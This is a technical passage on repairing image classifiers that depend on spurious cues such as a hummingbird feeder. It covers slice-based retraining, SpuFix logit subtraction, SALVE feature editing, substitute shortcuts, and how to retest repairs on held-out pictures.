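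Konforti and colleagues also distinguish slices by the repair they need. When the model gets the concepts wrong, it needs better training on those concepts. When it gets the concepts right but the class wrong, the combination was probably rare in training, and more images of that combination should help. For example, in a version of CelebA where the task was to recognise men and women, blonde men without a big nose made up about 1.5% of the relevant images, compared with 22% for the corresponding women. Konforti and colleagues leave the repairs to future work, so they have not tested these suggestions.

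*GH-ESD* does report repairs. In one experiment, the object detector Faster R-CNN often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. A vision-language model scored how well each bicycle in the COCO training set matched this description, and group DRO gave more weight to the images with high scores. The results are averages over three runs. Average precision is higher when a detector finds objects without reporting false ones, while average recall measures only how many it finds.

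| Repair | Average precision, bicycles | Average recall, bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.20 | 39.33 |
| Fine-tuning on all bicycle images | 28.58 | 41.14 |
| Fine-tuning with extra weight on the slice | 33.59 | 47.09 |

Since both repairs used bicycle photographs from the same collection, the extra five points of precision come from the weighting. The comparison doesn't show that the description was necessary, because giving more weight to any bicycle the detector missed might have done as well. It would also be useful to know what happened to the detector's other classes, and how much of the gain came from partly hidden bicycles.

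A second experiment repaired classifiers on Waterbirds and CelebA using slices from several methods. For three of the methods, only the final layer was fine-tuned, on images that fitted the slices well and images that didn't. For LADDER, its own procedure was used, which trains a classifier for each slice and combines their predictions. The table also gives the precision at 10 of each method's slices on CelebA.

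| Method | CelebA, precision at 10 | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | 0.90 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Domino | 0.90 | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| LADDER | 0.85 | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 88.2% | 90.4% |

FACTS and Domino find the affected group in CelebA equally well by this measure, but the repaired classifiers differ by almost 23 points. An engineer may need only ten well-chosen examples to see what is wrong, while retraining depends on sorting thousands of images correctly. On Waterbirds, the four methods are within 1.5 points of each other and their standard deviations are 1.4 to 2.8 points, so their ranking means little. LADDER's 89.6% is also well below the 92.4% in DEXTER's comparison, which shows why results from differently run experiments should not be ranked together.

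### Subtracting the feeder from the score

SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, requires no retraining and no new labels. It subtracts any positive contribution α from the directions they had found to be harmful:

repaired logit = original logit − (sum of max(α, 0) over the class's spurious directions)

It keeps negative contributions, because the absence of a feeder isn't simply the opposite of its presence.

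In the example of the bee on the feeder, the logit is 9 for "bee" and 10 for "hummingbird", and the feeder supplies 4 of those 10 points. If α captures all 4, the hummingbird logit drops to 6 and the probability of "bee" rises from 27% to 95%. If α captures only 2.5, "bee" is still the top class at 82%. But the same subtraction also applies to a real hummingbird at a feeder. If the bird is distant and contributes only 3 points, subtracting all 4 of the feeder's points lowers the hummingbird logit from 7 to 3, and another class may overtake it.

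A different classifier has different units, so SpuFix has to find the feeder feature in it. The method runs the class's original training images through the new network and looks for the direction whose strength correlates most closely with α in the first network. This requires the images' existing class labels but no manual inspection. Because the directions for several spurious features can overlap, the method calculates each feature's separate contribution before subtracting it.

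The table gives the results on Spurious ImageNet, where a higher AUC is better. All these networks date from 2023 or earlier.

| Classifier | AUC before | AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
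| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| EVA-G, pre-trained on larger collections | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The repair has almost no downside, and Neuhaus and colleagues recommend it for any ImageNet classifier. It helps the robust ResNet-50 most, but that test is partly circular because they chose the photographs by looking for the highest values of α in that network, and SpuFix subtracts the same α. A second robust ResNet-50, from another group, improved almost as much (from 0.651 to 0.764), so the repair also works on a similar network. The ordinary networks in the table gain between 0.003 and 0.025.

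SpuFix also works only on the directions that the two reviewers labelled spurious. If a classifier responds to something that never appears in a class's training photographs, SpuFix has no α to subtract.

### Editing features found by an autoencoder

Deleting a unit is risky because it may respond to several things. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, first trains a sparse autoencoder to break the classifier's activations into simpler features. Each feature l comes with a list of numbers cⱼ that describe how strongly it involves each unit j. To weaken the feature, SALVE permanently rescales the final layer's weights:

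new wᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

where i is a class and α is now the strength of the edit, not the contribution in SpuFix. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature.

Suppose a network has one unit that responds mostly to feeders and another that responds to birds, with weights of 1 and 3 for "hummingbird". If the autoencoder finds a feeder feature with c = (0.9, 0.1) and α is 1, the weights become 0.1 and 2.7.

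| Photograph | Activations (feeder, bird) | Logit before | Logit after | α at which the logit reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty feeder | 4, 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Bird, no feeder | 0, 2 | 6 | 5.4 | 10 |
| Bird at a feeder | 4, 2 | 10 | 5.8 | 10 |

The last column shows Flovik's "critical threshold". A low value means the score for that image depends heavily on the edited feature, so the measure could help engineers find other photographs that were labeled because of the feeder. The bird's own score also falls slightly, because the feeder feature involves the bird unit a little.

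Flovik tested SALVE mainly on a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Suppressing the feature for "church" reduced accuracy on that class to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. In a picture with both a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the label to "golf ball". Two other editing methods suppressed a class about equally well, so the argument for SALVE is that its edits are permanent and allow finer control.

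These experiments show that a feature can be controlled. A repair would also have to weaken the trigger while keeping the class, but the main test removed the class altogether. In an experiment closer to a repair, suppressing a feature for towers reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped, but left churches largely unaffected. It also slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws, apparently because the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against a chainsaw. Engineers who edit one feature therefore have to retest every class.

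### Keeping the model away from feeders

If engineers can't retrain or safely edit the network, they can restrict its use. They might place the camera where there are no feeders, or remove "hummingbird" from the possible answers if the application doesn't need it. They might also have a person review any image with a feeder. To flag those images, they could use the contribution α that SpuFix subtracts or a separate object detector.

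The workload is easy to estimate. Suppose a service handles a million images a day, 1 in 500 shows a feeder without a hummingbird, and the classifier labels 60% of these "hummingbird". That makes 1,200 false reports a day. An alarm that catches 90% of the feeders sends 1,800 of these images to a person and leaves 120 false reports. The person also has to review images of feeders that do have a hummingbird, which doesn't prevent any false reports.

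An alarm works poorly when the classifier misses an object because something else is absent. For the cow on the beach, the alarm would have to detect unusual surroundings, which have no obvious limit. A rule based on where feeders normally hang also doesn't protect against someone who brings one. A security system has to restrict who can place objects in front of the camera.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

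The main objection to all targeted repairs is that a network that loses one shortcut may rely more on another. For *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues built a dataset of city and country cars in which both the background and a second object in the picture indicate the class. Methods that reduced a network's reliance on one cue tended to increase its reliance on the other.

Repairing a network's reliance on one cue can make it rely more on another, because training raises a feature's weight in proportion to its activation and to how far the predicted probability falls below 1. Suppose a hummingbird photograph shows a feeder and red flowers, and the network gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.95. With a flower activation of 3 and a step size of 0.1, a training pass on this photograph raises the flowers' weight by 0.015. If a repair cuts the feeder's weight and the probability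 drops to 0.70, the next pass raises the flowers' weight by 0.09, six times as much. The bird's weight grows too, but by less than the flowers' if the bird is small and the flowers fill the frame. Red flowers are already a known trigger for "hummingbird", so the network could plausibly come to rely on them instead of the feeder.

One option is to balance all the known cues at once. With two classes and k cues that are each present or absent, group DRO needs 2 × 2ᵏ groups. Two cues require eight groups and ten require 2,048, most of which would contain few or no images. Li and colleagues propose training a separate final layer for each known shortcut and combining the layers. This avoids dividing the data so finely, but someone still has to name the shortcuts.

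Another response is to avoid retraining. SpuFix lowers one class's score without changing the model's weights, so the model can't come to rely more on red flowers to predict "hummingbird". This approach seems to merit more attention than it gets, although it doesn't fully solve the problem. The model must still give an empty feeder one of the 1,000 labels, and if "hummingbird" no longer scores highest, the label that replaces it may be just as wrong. The chainsaw results in Flovik's experiment also show that editing a model without retraining can change its results for an unrelated class.

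The most general way to deal with substitute shortcuts is to search again after every repair. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024), Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, who also developed RLPO, use reinforcement learning to explore which conditions make a model fail. People then indicate which failures matter most, and the researchers fine-tune the model to make those failures less likely. Repeating this process can catch a substitute shortcut without anyone having to predict it, provided the search can find it.

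Searches may always find more failures. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a digit network to recognise fooling images, new searches still found others after many rounds of retraining. Engineers therefore need to decide when to stop based on the harm the remaining triggers would cause, measured for example by the expected number of errors per million images, rather than wait for a search that finds none.

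### Retesting on what the repair never used

A repaired model will almost always do better on the pictures that guided the repair. Before starting, engineers should therefore set aside some feeder designs, some real photographs and at least one generator. They can then compare the old and new models on the same pictures:

| Test pictures | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Empty feeders of the designs set aside | The model learned to ignore particular feeders only |
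| Empty feeders from the unused generator, and real ones | The model learned traces of the first generator |
| Bees and other birds on feeders | The feeder still outweighs the animal |
| Hummingbirds with and without feeders | The repair removed useful evidence |
| Red flowers, and triggers from a new search | Another shortcut has taken the feeder's place |
| Ordinary test images of every class | The repair damaged something unrelated |

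The number of pictures needed to detect an improvement depends on how common the error was. If a trigger worked 60% of the time and now works 30% of the time, about 40 pictures for each model would usually reveal the difference. Detecting a halving of the 0.72% rate at which the classifier labeled flies on flowers "bee" would take about 6,500 pictures for each model. Running both models on the same pictures reduces these numbers somewhat, because it removes the variation between sets of pictures.

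How engineers choose the test photographs matters as much as how many they use. Feeder photographs collected without consulting any model would test SpuFix more fairly than the ones Neuhaus and colleagues selected by α, and would show whether the repair works on feeders in general. If the engineers adjust the repair after a poor result, they need new photographs for the next test, because they have used the old ones to tune the repair.
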